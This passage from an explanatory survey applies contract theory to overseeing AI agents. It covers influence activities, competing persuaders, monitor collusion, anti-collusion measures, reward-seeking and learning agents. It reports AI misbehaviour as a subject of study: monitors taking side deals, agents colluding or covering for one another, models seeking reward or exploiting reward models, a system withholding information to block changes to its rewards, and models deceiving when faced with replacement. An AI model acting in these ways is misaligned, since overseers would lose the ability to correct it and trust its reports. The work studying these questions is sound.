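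Suppose two agents want a follow-on assignment worth $R$ to whichever gets it, and the overseer gives it to the agent whose report looks better. Polishing a report by an amount $p$ costs $p^2/2$. As in the earlier tournament, a small extra amount raises an evenly matched agent's chance of winning by half that amount. Each agent therefore chooses $p = R/2$, and the total cost is

$$2 \times \frac{(R/2)^2}{2} = \frac{R^2}{4}.$$

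With $R = 2$, the agents together waste 1, and neither improves its chances. Even if the overseer knows that both reports are polished and discounts them accordingly, an agent that stopped polishing would look worse than its rival.

If this effort takes the place of useful work, the overseer does better to toss a coin unless choosing the better agent is worth at least 1 more. Milgrom recommended limiting discretion mainly over decisions that matter a great deal to employees but little to the organisation. An overseer can also reduce the stakes. Halving $R$ cuts the waste to a quarter, because each agent polishes half as much and the waste grows with the square of the amount of polishing.

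A tournament with sabotage has a similar structure, but its prize gap is something the overseer creates to encourage effort. Influence activities can arise even when the overseer isn't trying to motivate anyone. If it chooses between two coding agents' patches after reading the agents' own summaries, both agents have a reason to put effort into their summaries. Committing in advance to choose by a fixed set of tests removes that reason, but also prevents the overseer from using any useful information in the summaries.

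### Competing advisers can correct one another

Advisers with a stake in the decision can help an overseer if they compete to inform it. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out the basic model of persuasion in 2011. A sender commits to a rule for what it will reveal in each situation. The receiver knows the rule, interprets the message accordingly, and takes the action that is best for itself. The sender can't make the receiver believe something that contradicts the rule, but it can choose a rule that leaves out inconvenient facts.

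Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give a courtroom example with two senders. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. Both lawyers know the truth, but they want different verdicts:

- The prosecutor gets 2 for convicting a guilty defendant, 1 for convicting an innocent one, and nothing for an acquittal.
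- The defence lawyer gets 2 for acquitting an innocent defendant, 1 for acquitting a guilty one, and nothing for a conviction.

Without any information the judge convicts everyone and averages 1.67. Full information would raise this to 2.

Suppose each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. A defendant reported as innocent is equally likely to be innocent or guilty, and the judge breaks the tie by acquitting. The judge now has more information but still averages 1.67.

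This can't be an equilibrium once the lawyers take each other into account, because the prosecutor averages 0.67 and could get 1.33 by revealing the truth in every case. The two lawyers' payoffs always add up to the judge's, so whenever the judge averages less than 2, at least one lawyer gets less than it would if the truth came out, and that lawyer can reveal the truth alone. Every equilibrium therefore gives the judge an average of 2, even though neither lawyer shares the judge's goal.

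The judge needs advisers with different biases, because two prosecutors wouldn't have this effect. Each prosecutor averages 1.67 if the judge convicts everyone and 1.33 if the truth comes out, so both would stay silent.

In *Competition in Persuasion* (2016), Gentzkow and Kamenica found that competition can either increase or reduce the information that senders reveal. They identified the condition under which competing senders always reveal at least as much as colluding ones: each sender must be able to bring about any more informative outcome on its own, whatever the others reveal. This holds in the courtroom because both lawyers know everything. It can fail if each adviser holds only one piece of the evidence, because no adviser could then disclose the whole truth alone.

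### A market of misaligned systems

Collina and colleagues extend this argument to a user who consults several AI systems, each of which serves its provider's goals. The user and the systems may know different things and can talk over many rounds. Let $u(a,y)$ be the user's payoff from action $a$ when the state of the world is $y$, and $U_i(a,y)$ the payoff of system $i$, all between 0 and 1. The systems satisfy "market alignment" with an error of $\varepsilon$ if there are weights $w_i$, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant $c$ such that for every action and state

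$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The user's goals must therefore be close to some weighted average of the systems' goals, apart from a constant, though no single system's goals need to be close to the user's.

Suppose a doctor can choose between two drugs and consults two systems, one sponsored by each manufacturer. Each system's goal rewards good treatment but adds a bonus of 0.2 for its sponsor's drug. Averaging the two goals adds 0.1 to both drugs, which doesn't affect the choice between them. If only one manufacturer has a system, nothing offsets its bias.

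The main theorem states that in every equilibrium the user gets at least

$$U^* - 2\varepsilon,$$

where $U^*$ is what the user would get from one perfectly aligned system. The proof follows the courtroom argument. Any system could switch to behaving as a perfectly aligned one would. In equilibrium no system gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs can't rise either, and the user's payoff stays within $\varepsilon$ of that average before and after the switch. An error of 0.05 thus costs the user at most 0.1. The theorem requires the user's decision to be the same whichever system makes the switch, which holds if an aligned system could lead the user to the best possible action.

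Collina and colleagues also prove the same bound for a user who tests all the systems and then deals only with the best one, and this result does not need that requirement. If the user got less than the bound, at least one provider would gain by offering an aligned system and winning the user over.

A third version replaces the fully rational user with one who honestly reports its beliefs in each round and sometimes picks a slightly inferior action. This sounds more realistic, but the guarantee becomes weak. With two possible actions, the formulas in the proof require more than 100 trillion rounds of conversation to get the estimation error for each action down to 0.1 with 95% probability. Far fewer rounds might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't show this.

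Whether real systems satisfy the condition depends on why they differ. Collina and colleagues show that if each system's goals equal the user's plus independent random error, a large enough group will very probably satisfy it. For 10 actions, 10 states, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives a group size of 415. Independence is a strong assumption because developers often use similar data and methods. A bias that all the systems share remains in every weighted average, so competition between them can't remove it.

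They tested the condition on three datasets:

- **Moral judgments.** GPT-4.1-mini rated 1,000 scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for the human, and under 100 rewordings of it, which stood in for the AI systems. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single system.
- **Film ratings.** The target was people's average rating of each film. A weighted average of 100 simulated systems cut the error by about 71%, while a simple average did worse than the best single system.
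- **Opinion polls.** Weighted combinations of nine language models' answers matched individual Americans' answers better than the best single model did.

The film and poll results are more informative than the moral test, because in that test the "human" was the same model as the systems. All three tests measure average error, while the condition as stated limits the largest error. The tests also fit the weights to known human answers. Someone checking the condition would need to do this, but a user doesn't need to for the theorem to apply. None of these systems had anything to gain from the user's decision, so the tests examine the condition, not the effects of competition.

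To examine competition, Collina and colleagues computed equilibria for small payoff tables with up to six systems, without using language models to choose strategies. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, as expected, and often did better, which is the more useful finding. In most cases, adding a second system brought a significant gain.

Their equilibria also cover only cases where one system changes its behaviour at a time. Systems that can coordinate or compensate one another may be able to keep the user from benefiting.

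### Side deals with a monitor

An overseer who can't watch an agent directly may appoint a monitor, but the monitor and the agent can then collude. Jean Tirole introduced the standard model of this problem in a 1986 paper on collusion in organisations.

Suppose a task costs a worker 2 if it is easy and 6 if it is hard. Both are equally likely, and only the worker knows which applies. The overseer needs the task done either way, so it pays 6, and the worker gains 4 whenever the task is easy. When the task is easy, a monitor finds proof of this half the time. The monitor can hide the proof but can't forge it. If the monitor is honest, the overseer pays the worker only 2 when it sees proof. That saves 4 in a quarter of all cases, or 1 on average.

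But the worker would pay the monitor up to 4 to keep the proof hidden. The overseer can make the scheme collusion-proof by paying the monitor 4 for each proof, but this uses up the whole saving. A monitor is therefore worth having only if side deals are inefficient, meaning that the monitor receives less than the worker gives up. If the monitor receives half, perhaps because the two must exchange favours instead of money, a reward of 2 is enough. The overseer then saves 2 per proof, or 0.5 on average.

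The reward needed to prevent the deal is therefore the worker's stake multiplied by the share of a bribe that reaches the monitor. The overseer can lower this amount by making side deals harder or by reducing the stake.

In Tirole's model, the overseer loses nothing by ruling out bribes, because it can pay the monitor directly to bring about any outcome a bribe would have produced. Ruling them out can leave the overseer worse off when some monitors are honest regardless of pay. If three-quarters of them are, tolerating bribes costs the overseer 4 in a quarter of the cases where the monitor has proof, or 1 on average, while rewarding every monitor costs 2.

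An overseer can also create the bribe by accident. If it trains a monitoring model on a quarter of the worker's reward, disclosing proof that a task is easy lowers the worker's reward by 4 and therefore the monitor's by 1. The monitor then needs a reward of at least 1 to be willing to report. Joint rewards may help teammates cooperate, but they make a monitor less independent.

### Agreements among competitors

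Agents who compete for a prize can agree to compete less. In the earlier tournament, a prize gap of 2 led each agent to work at effort level 1, at a cost of 0.5. If both stop working, their chances of winning stay equal and each saves 0.5, while the overseer pays the same prizes for no output.

In a single round the agreement fails, because an agent whose rival is idle gains about 0.33 by secretly exerting an effort of 2/3. If the contest repeats, the rival may respond by working again, and the cheating agent then loses the 0.5 it would have saved in each later round. The agreement can then hold if the agents value the next round at least 40% as much as the present one. Collusion is therefore easier when the same agents meet repeatedly and can see what the others did.

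Competitors can reach a collusive result without any agreement. Suppose an advertising campaign costs 3, brings a firm 10 in profit and takes 8 from its rival. Each firm gains 7 by running one, whatever the other does, so both run one and each ends up with 10 − 8 − 3 = −1. Suppose instead that both firms leave their advertising to the same agent and pay it a commission equal to their full profit on each sale. A campaign for one firm would raise the agent's commission from that firm by 10, lower its commission from the other by 8, and cost 3. The agent would lose 1 on each campaign, so it runs none, which is what the firms would have agreed to do.

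Bernheim and Whinston point out that this arrangement looks competitive because each firm picks its own agent and pays only for its own sales. The same logic could apply to rival companies that delegate decisions to one AI supplier. Petrol stations that share pricing software raise a similar concern.

### Borrowing from competition law

Governments have long experience of preventing collusion among people and companies. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, sort these methods into five groups and, for each group, propose a counterpart for AI agents.

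| Measure | Human example | Counterpart for AI agents | A main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions** | Fines, bans from public contracts | Lower rewards, loss of tools, exclusion | Finding which agent or training step is responsible |
| **Leniency and whistleblowing** | Immunity for the first cartel member to confess | Immunity for the first agent to report, rewards for agents that detect collusion | Checking whether reports are true |
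| **Monitoring and auditing** | Statistical screening of bids | Logs, monitoring agents, random audits | Telling coordination from similar training |
| **Market design** | Sealed bids, easier entry | Limited messages, varied models, new participants | Losing useful cooperation |
| **Governance** | Independent observers, staff rotation | Separate auditors, staged release, human power to shut agents down | Too many interactions for people to review |

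Leniency is a cheaper way to address the problem in Tirole's model, because the overseer can reward a report by waiving a penalty instead of paying for it. In the European truck cartel, for instance, the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel.

Suppose two agents each gain 4 by colluding, and each faces a penalty of 20 if the overseer finds out, which happens 10% of the time. Colluding is worth 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 2 to each on average. If the first to report keeps its gain and escapes the penalty, reporting is worth 4, so neither agent can rely on the other's silence. The overseer could also add a bounty for reporting. But when one agent reports the other, the pair loses only 20 − 4 − 4 = 12 in total, so with a bounty above 12 they could profit by colluding and taking turns to report. Idowu and colleagues warn about this kind of exploitation.

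In 2023, Banerjee proposed a rule for programs that set prices. The overseer guarantees revenue to the first seller that cuts its price if rivals retaliate with cuts of their own. This protects that seller from the retaliation that would otherwise keep prices high. If the rule works as intended, every seller returns to competitive prices and the overseer never has to pay.

Leniency for confessing may work less well for AI agents than for people, because an agent can confess only if it has some awareness of colluding. Programs that learned by trial and error to keep prices high may have no internal representation of an agreement, and so nothing to report. A developer can also evade sanctions by releasing a slightly altered copy of a penalised agent under a new name.

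Some of these measures also conflict. Sanctions and reputations depend on stable identities, but Idowu and colleagues suggest changing agents' names regularly so that they can't form lasting partnerships. An overseer could do both by hiding agents' identities from one another and keeping its own record of who they are. Limits on communication are harder to reconcile with leniency, because agents need a reliable way to report collusion.

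Most of these proposals have not yet been tested on AI agents. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation in which a large enough penalty on above-average prices nearly eliminated collusion between learning programs. Prices are easy to compare with an average, but many tasks have no similar benchmark. Two coding agents that settle on the same file format may be cooperating usefully, while two reviewing agents that settle on the same lenient standard may be colluding. To tell these cases apart, the overseer needs to know what the agents would have done if they had worked independently.

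## How trained agents differ from contracted agents

A contract influences an agent that already wants something and can calculate how to get it, whereas training changes the agent itself by making rewarded outputs more probable. The mathematics often looks the same because both make a payment or reward depend on behaviour, but contract theory's predictions depend on assumptions that a model in training may not satisfy. If an overseer instead pays another company for its AI agent's results, the theory applies to that company as it would to any supplier, because the company can refuse the contract, has costs and reads the terms.

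### Refusal, risk and effort

A model in training can't refuse its rewards. In Segal's platform example, the overseer profited from a harmful change because each agent's acceptance made refusal worse for the other. That distortion disappears when agents can't refuse, but the overseer also no longer has to compensate them. Joining cost each agent 4 and brought the overseer 2 per agent. If that cost is computing time the overseer pays for, it would lose 4 overall by training both agents to join, so it won't. If the cost falls on the agents' users, the overseer keeps all 4 it gains, more than the 2 it kept when it had to pay the agents.

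Formal models of AI agents usually still let the agent refuse. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) represents refusal as a "terminate" action that costs the agent nothing and pays it nothing. An overseer could let a trained model end a task in the same way, but would also decide the reward for ending it.

Standard reinforcement learning also removes the assumption of risk aversion. It raises the average reward, so the $r$ in the common-agency formula is zero and incentives need not weaken as the number of principals grows. Noise still slows learning, though more attempts can make up for it.

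Some training rules do depart from risk neutrality. Suppose a model answers a question eight times. Four answers are safe and earn 1 each. The other four are gambles, each with a 20% chance of earning 10 and otherwise nothing, so each is worth 2 on average. The update in Code-A1 subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's spread. Under this update, each gamble scores about −0.2 on average and each safe answer about +0.2, so the model learns to play safe even though it has no dislike of risk. This happens because a rare win increases the spread as well as the average, and dividing by the larger spread greatly reduces the win's score.

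The same division undermines the randomised contracts described earlier, in which the overseer inspects one time in a hundred and gives a reward of 100 if it finds careful work. If the overseer deducts the cost of care from the reward and four of the eight attempts are careful, there is a 96% chance that it inspects none of those four, in which case the update favours careless work. Even with a reward of 200, the update still favours careless work on average, although that reward would be more than enough to motivate an agent that understood the odds.

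In training, effort lowers an agent's reward only if the overseer penalizes it, for instance by deducting something for each token. In Winter's two-agent example, careful work lowers an agent's payoff by 1. Without that deduction, any bonus makes careful work the better choice whatever the partner does, so the equilibrium in which both are careless disappears. A penalty for effort can bring it back. Effort has a real cost in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), where an agent chooses which language model to run and how much effort to spend, and the principal can't observe either choice.

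Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives for people address motivation, but AI agents often fail because they lack the competence for an unfamiliar task. Training with rewards can improve competence, but only if the model sometimes produces better outputs for the update to reinforce.

Economists advise against paying teachers by test scores, because teachers would neglect whatever the tests don't measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the same reasoning to AI, suggesting that a self-driving car may need weaker rewards for speed if the overseer can't reliably reward considerate driving. Teachers face this trade-off because their energy is limited. A model has no such limit, but a single manoeuvre often can't be both as fast and as considerate as possible.

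### Knowledge, threats and control

A contracted agent responds to the rewards the principal announces, whereas a trained agent responds to the rewards it has received. Announcing a reward rule to a trained agent therefore does nothing by itself, and a secret rule works as well as a public one. Segal's distinction between public and private offers matters less for trained agents, because they adjust to what the other agents do whether or not they know what the overseer has offered them.

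Threats are less effective on trained agents than on contracted ones. Many contracts rely on a penalty that is never imposed, because the agent foresees it and behaves. A training update, however, can penalise only what the model has done. Suppose a model takes some harmful action once in a million attempts. In 100,000 training attempts, there is about a 10% chance that the action occurs at all. If it doesn't, the size of the penalty makes no difference, and the model will take the action about ten times in 10 million uses after release. The overseer can stage situations in training that provoke the action, but only if it thinks of them.

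Telling a language model about a penalty deters it only if it wants to avoid the penalty. Kolt observes that AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, so fines and imprisonment may not deter them. Giving them such interests could backfire, because an agent that cared about its own resources would have the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down.

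Economists usually take an agent's preferences as fixed, but an overseer can change a model's preferences by retraining it. The overseer can also test copies of the model in many situations, restore an earlier version, or rerun a task with one agent replaced. These options make hidden actions easier to investigate and some collusion harder. In the repeated tournament, two competitors kept their agreement to stay idle because each valued the next round. Resetting the agents after every round would remove that incentive. Training can still reinforce a collusive habit that earned both agents high rewards.

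Changing a person's contract normally requires their consent, and often a payment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a powerful AI system might anticipate a change to its rewards and withhold information to prevent it. This would give the system something like a person's right to refuse a change to their contract.

| Contract theory assumes that | In training | What changes |
|---|---|---|
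| The agent can refuse | The model can't leave | Distortions through refusal lapse, and so does the duty to cover costs |
| The agent dislikes risk | The usual target is average reward, though some update rules penalise gambles | Incentives need not weaken as principals multiply |
| Effort is costly | It is costly only if the reward includes a charge | Without a charge, Winter's careless equilibrium disappears |
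| The agent knows the rule | Only rewards received have an effect | Announcements and secrecy matter less |
| Threats deter | Penalties apply only to what the model has done | Rare harms may go undeterred, however large the penalty |
| Preferences are fixed | The overseer can alter, copy or reset the agent | Hidden actions are easier to investigate |

The last column describes a model shaped by past rewards. A model that understands its training and wants reward would behave more like a contracted agent.

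### Reward as a signal and as a goal

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that a system trained with rewards need not have reward as its goal. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would qualify if it chose the reward over the pizza. Turner argues that training doesn't generally produce such agents, because the update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that computation need not refer to reward. He limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model's behaviour directly in response to reward. Code-A1 uses a method of this kind.

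A system may learn something other than the reward or the task. OpenAI gives the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

The reply to Turner is that a capable model may know it is in training, and that pursuing reward is then a simple goal that does well in every training task. Others would do as well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motives that training could favour:

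- a system may want high reward in the current episode, which is the usual picture of a reward-seeker;
- it may want each individual action reinforced;
- it may want to be deployed, whatever reward it gets.

Differences in agents' goals matter when several agents interact. A system whose only goal is reward in the current episode has no reason to give up some of that reward for a partner's help in a later one. A system whose goal is to be deployed might make that trade, and might cover for another agent if doing so improved both agents' chances of deployment.

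There is some evidence that trained models seek reward. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model, deciding what to tell a board, tries to work out which answer would "maximize final reward". The model uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, so its goal is hard to identify. Some people who saw similar reasoning in o3, an OpenAI model, after a stage of reinforcement learning concluded that it was merely seeking reward in the current episode. A researcher who had examined it objected, in a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, that the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is".

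Researchers can also instill the motive deliberately. In 2025 Anthropic described a language model that its researchers had taught about flaws in reward models and then trained to exploit some of them. The model then did other things it believed reward models would score highly, including things that training had never rewarded. Past reinforcement alone can't easily explain this, since the new behaviour depended on the model's beliefs about scoring. But the researchers set out to create this motive, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary training does.

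A model that seeks the grader's approval and a model that aims to do the task well act alike whenever the grader rewards good work, so behaviour in training can't show which kind a model is. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers train the model further on invented documents about what the grader rewards, so that its beliefs about the grader conflict with the intended task. If its behaviour then follows those beliefs, it is seeking reward. This is better evidence than the model's written reasoning, since a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it.

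An overseer should therefore not assume that the same table fits every model. An announced rule, a threat or another agent's promise can change a reward-seeker's behavior before anyone carries it out. For a model with trained habits, the overseer has to look at what the rewards reinforced.

### How learning selects an equilibrium

If a set of contracts has several equilibria, the starting point of learning often decides which one the agents reach. Take Winter's two coding agents again, with a charge of 1 for careful work, and give each a bonus of 3 if the program runs. If the partner is careful with probability $p$, careful work makes the program run with probability $(1+p)/2$ and careless work with probability $(1+p)/4$. An agent's gain from being careful is

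$$\frac{3(1+p)}{4} - 1,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 1/3.

If both agents start out careful 40% of the time, each earns more reward by being careful, so each becomes more careful, which increases the other's reward for care. If both start at 20%, each earns more by being careless, and they become less careful until neither is careful at all. The overseer uses the same reward rule in both cases. If one starts above 1/3 and the other below, the first becomes less careful and the second more careful, and the outcome depends on their starting points and how fast each learns.

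Splitting almost the same total into bonuses just above 4 and just above 2, as in Winter's scheme, removes the careless equilibrium, but the learners may take a long time to become careful. Suppose the bonuses are 4.1 and 2.1, both agents start out working carefully 20% of the time, and each agent's log-odds of careful work change at a rate equal to its gain from care. The second agent benefits from care only when the first is careful more than about 90% of the time. Before that happens, the second agent's rate of careful work falls below one in a million. A real learner would by then have stopped trying careful work, so there would be nothing to reinforce when care became beneficial.

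The overseer can avoid this by training the agents in turn. It holds the second agent at 20% while the first learns to be careful, and then trains the second with a partner that is already careful. Alternatively, it can give both agents a bonus well above 4, since it doesn't need to save money on rewards in training. Contracted agents don't need this training, because each can work out in advance that the other will be careful.

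### Credit in a growing team

Shared rewards also make it harder for each learner to find out what its own actions achieved. Suppose each agent in a team succeeds at its task 60% of the time if it is careful and 40% if it isn't, and every agent's reward is the team's total number of successes. An agent's care raises the average reward by 0.2 whatever the size of the team, but the other agents' results add noise. With $n$ agents, the reward has a variance of about $0.24n$. To detect the effect of care at two standard errors, an agent needs about $48n$ careful and $48n$ careless attempts, which is about 50 of each for an agent alone and almost 5,000 of each for an agent in a team of 100. This is separate from the free-rider problem, since every agent here receives the full team score and its incentive is therefore correct but hard to detect.

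A difference reward removes much of the noise. It gives an agent the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that agent:

$$D_i = G(\text{everyone}) - G(\text{everyone except } i).$$

In the example, this is agent $i$'s own success or failure, so about 50 attempts of each kind are enough for a team of any size. The agent can't influence the second term of $D_i$, so whatever raises $D_i$ also raises the team's score. VCG contracts likewise subtract an amount that depends only on the other principals' reports.

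The second term is hard to compute. The overseer may have to run the task again for every agent, so a team of 100 would need 101 evaluations per round. This is possible because agents can be copied and reset. The overseer must also decide what "without the agent" means. In a pipeline where every agent is essential, removing any one of them reduces the score to zero, so each agent's difference reward equals the full team score and is no improvement on it. The overseer can instead replace the agent's output with a standard one, such as a carelessly written half of the program in Winter's example.

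Difference rewards don't solve the coordination problem. They subtract a term the agent can't influence, so its gain from careful work stays the same. The two coding agents therefore still have the same two equilibria, and may learn the wrong one faster.

### Contracts with agents that learn

Some theorists keep the contract but replace the agent that calculates its best action with one that learns from experience. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies a "mean-based" learner, which mostly chooses whichever action would have earned it the most so far. Several common learning algorithms behave this way, and a principal can exploit them by changing the contract.

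In their example, a successful project is worth 1 to the principal:

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full effort | 1/2 | 1 |

The best fixed contract pays either 1/3 or 2/3 for success, and the principal keeps 1/3 per round either way. Suppose she instead pays slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the rounds and nothing afterwards. In the first half, the agent works fully and earns about 1/6 per round, while the principal keeps about 1/3. Once pay stops, the agent loses 1/2 per round with full effort but only 1/6 with moderate effort. It switches to moderate effort and continues until the end, because the gains it recorded for that action in the first half offset the later losses. The principal now receives 1/2 per round without paying anything. Over all the rounds, she averages 5/12 per round, a quarter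 more than under the best fixed contract, and the agent ends with nothing.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, if the principal uses only linear contracts, it is always optimal to pay the agent a fixed share for a time and then pay nothing. In some problems, this plan leaves both parties better off than the best fixed contract. But the principal gains nothing over the best fixed contract when the agent is a more sophisticated learner, one that checks, for each action it took, whether a different action would have been better on those occasions. The principal's advantage also shrinks if she doesn't know how long the relationship will last.

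The overseer can stop rewarding a model once its training has ended. *Two notions of a goal* explains that an agent with a training cut-off still acts after deployment but no longer learns from feedback. It can therefore continue indefinitely to do what training reinforced. An agent that keeps learning after deployment may change its behaviour when the rewards stop.

The principal can also profit if the agent misunderstands the world. Suppose careful work costs an agent 1 and leads to result A half the time and result B 10% of the time, while careless work leads to neither. If the agent knows these odds, the principal can promise 2 for result A, which costs her 1 on average. If the agent instead believes that careful work leads to result B 40% of the time, she can promise 2.5 for result B. The agent then expects to earn 1, but she pays only 0.25 on average. Yılmaz and colleagues found the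 same pattern of higher promised pay and lower actual pay in simulations with randomly generated costs and rewards. Their agent never corrects its mistake, but a learning agent would if it kept training on actual payments.

Often the principal has to learn too. Dütting and colleagues measure her regret, meaning how far she falls short of the best single contract in hindsight. Over $S$ rounds, a good algorithm can keep the regret from linear contracts to roughly $S^{2/3}$. If she considers contracts of any shape, with $m$ possible outcomes, the regret can't grow more slowly than

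$$S^{\,1-1/(m+2)}.$$

For a million rounds and ten outcomes, ignoring constants, the first is 10,000 and the second is more than 300,000. Linear contracts are easier to learn because the principal's profit varies more regularly as she changes the share. In an experiment in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, a principal tried 21 shares over 3,000 episodes and settled close to the theoretically recommended share. Her agent chose between two small language models to solve mathematics problems, but it had finished training and no longer adapted.

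In other models, agents plan ahead. An agent might accept a low payment now to reach a situation where later contracts pay better. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a principal who knows the environment can still compute the best contracts efficiently by working backwards from the final step. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026), both sides learn while the agent's actions affect the principal. The principal first estimates which payments will change the agent's behaviour, then uses them to steer it. Their combined welfare approaches the best possible level, provided that the agent explores enough and its own regret stays low.

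These models drop the assumption of risk aversion but still assume that the agent is motivated by payment, so they fit a supplier's adaptive software better than they fit a model in training. Most of them also have only one agent, and Guruganesh and colleagues listed contracts for a team of learners as an open question.

### How far the economists' frame reaches

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* makes the strongest claim for the economists' approach. When one AI agent delegates to others, the supervisor can't see everything a subagent has read, what its weights compute, or all of its reasoning. The subagent's goals may also differ from the supervisor's. As evidence, the paper cites experiments in which models behaved deceptively, some after learning that they might be replaced.

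The hidden information is real, but the economists' remedies need more than that to work. In the paper's example, a mining company can't see how hard its employee works. By paying $100 for a good find and nothing otherwise, the company raises its expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works because the miner wants money and dislikes effort. A subagent that secretly wants to avoid replacement also has a goal that diverges from its overseer's, but a bonus would influence it only if the bonus helped it avoid replacement.

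Kolt finds that AI agents raise problems of hidden information and doubtful loyalty, but he doubts that pay, monitoring and penalties will control them. Human monitors are too slow for systems that act at great speed and scale, and AI monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. He also notes that evidence of AI agents pursuing their own interests is limited, though growing.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a person brings their own interests to a job, while an AI system gets its goal from its designer, so in principle the system and the designer share a goal. They conflict when the reward the designer wrote differs from what the designer wanted, much as a contract fails to cover every situation. Someone paid to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase that the contract never mentioned, because law, custom and the prospect of blame also guide their behaviour,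 whereas a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path. Language models learn a good deal about such customs from human writing, but they may still break them when the reward favours doing so.

Economists and AI researchers have also disagreed about how much the theory can predict. Robin Hanson argued that the literature on agency gives little reason to expect disaster from delegating to AI, because agents usually extract only modest "rents", meaning gains from the principal's limited control. Hanson was criticising a scenario described by Paul Christiano, who doesn't think it requires unusually large rents. AI systems might gain influence through ordinary rents and later use it outside their assigned task, and agency models don't cover what agents do with their gains.

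Most of these models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent can take, and few include an agent more capable than the principal. Because they leave out unforeseen actions, they can't be used to show that a catastrophic one is unlikely.

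## Experiments with learning agents and language models

Experiments can show whether AI agents respond to incentives as the theories predict, but the kind of agent matters. Some experiments use agents that learn from the rewards they receive, while others use a language model that only reads about rewards in its instructions and isn't trained further. None of these experiments tests common agency.

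### Learners that receive payments

Researchers first tried contracts on small reinforcement-learning programs in simple games. Many of these games involve the same conflict as the shared computing cluster described earlier. In 2022, Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell let one agent propose a contract that moves reward between agents when something observable happens. The other agents can accept or veto it. The transfers add up to zero, so cooperation needs no reward from outside the group.

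They proved that contracts can make every stable outcome of such a game the best one for the group, provided the agents can observe everything and have a rich enough set of contracts to choose from. In their experiments, however, they chose the possible contracts for each game by hand, which made learning easier but also gave the agents guidance on where to look for a solution.

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added an outside principal that learns what to pay the agents. Its goal is to maximise the agents' total reward while paying as little as possible. They tested this in the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a seven-by-seven grid. Each agent gets five times as much reward for a coin of its own colour as for one of the other colour.

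If the two values are 5 and 1, a red agent that takes a blue coin gains 1, and the blue agent misses the chance of gaining 5. Leaving aside the time it takes to reach coins, an extra reward of just over 1 for leaving the coin alone would change the red agent's choice and raise the total gained from coins by 4. It is hard to know when to offer this reward, because it achieves nothing if the red agent would have left the coin anyway.

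Ivanov and colleagues compared their learning principal with a simpler, hand-coded payment scheme modelled on the earlier contracts. With the same total subsidy, the hand-coded scheme achieved significantly lower welfare. The learning principal first trained with access to the agents' own estimates of each action's value, which a real overseer may lack. The researchers then tested its payments on agents that it could not look inside, and the results still came close to the intended equilibrium. The test involved only two agents in a toy world, and the payments went straight into the agents' rewards.

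*Contracting for LLM Delegation* tests whether an agent switches from a weaker, cheaper language model to a stronger, more expensive one at the payment level that theory predicts. The agent receives a share of the value of correct answers, pays for the tokens it uses, and sets its own token limit.

In one pairing, the stronger model costs four times as much per token. With enough tokens it solves about 82% of a set of mathematics problems, while the weaker model solves about 50%. Putting the paper's fitted values into its formulas gives the agent's profit, in percentage points of accuracy:

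| Agent's share | Profit with weaker model | Profit with stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 20.3 | 23.6 |

The two profits are equal at a share of about 0.37, so the agent should switch to the stronger model there. The agent learned to make this choice with a bandit algorithm, which tries options and keeps a running estimate of what each one earns. The language models only answered the questions, and their weights never changed. After 2,000 rounds, the agent switched at a share of about 0.41.

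The experiment covered 14 pairings of model and benchmark. In ten of them, theory predicted a switch, and the learned switching point was always within 16% of the predicted one. In the other four, theory predicted that one model would be better at every share, and the algorithm always chose that model.

The agreement is good, but the test conditions favoured the theory. The researchers fitted the theoretical curves to the same models and questions, used a single random seed, and gave the algorithm inputs that matched the mathematical form of the theoretical solution. A simpler algorithm showed similar trends but learned more slowly.

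A second version of the experiment put three larger language models in the agent's place, without training them. Each one read the results of the last 20 rounds before choosing. All three picked the stronger model more often as the share rose, but two picked it too often below the switching point. All three also set token limits below the theoretical optimum. A prompted model may therefore respond to a contract in the right direction without finding its best response. Both versions had one principal and one agent, so they test the theory's account of incentives but not of interdependence.

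### Language models trained to win, or trained as a team

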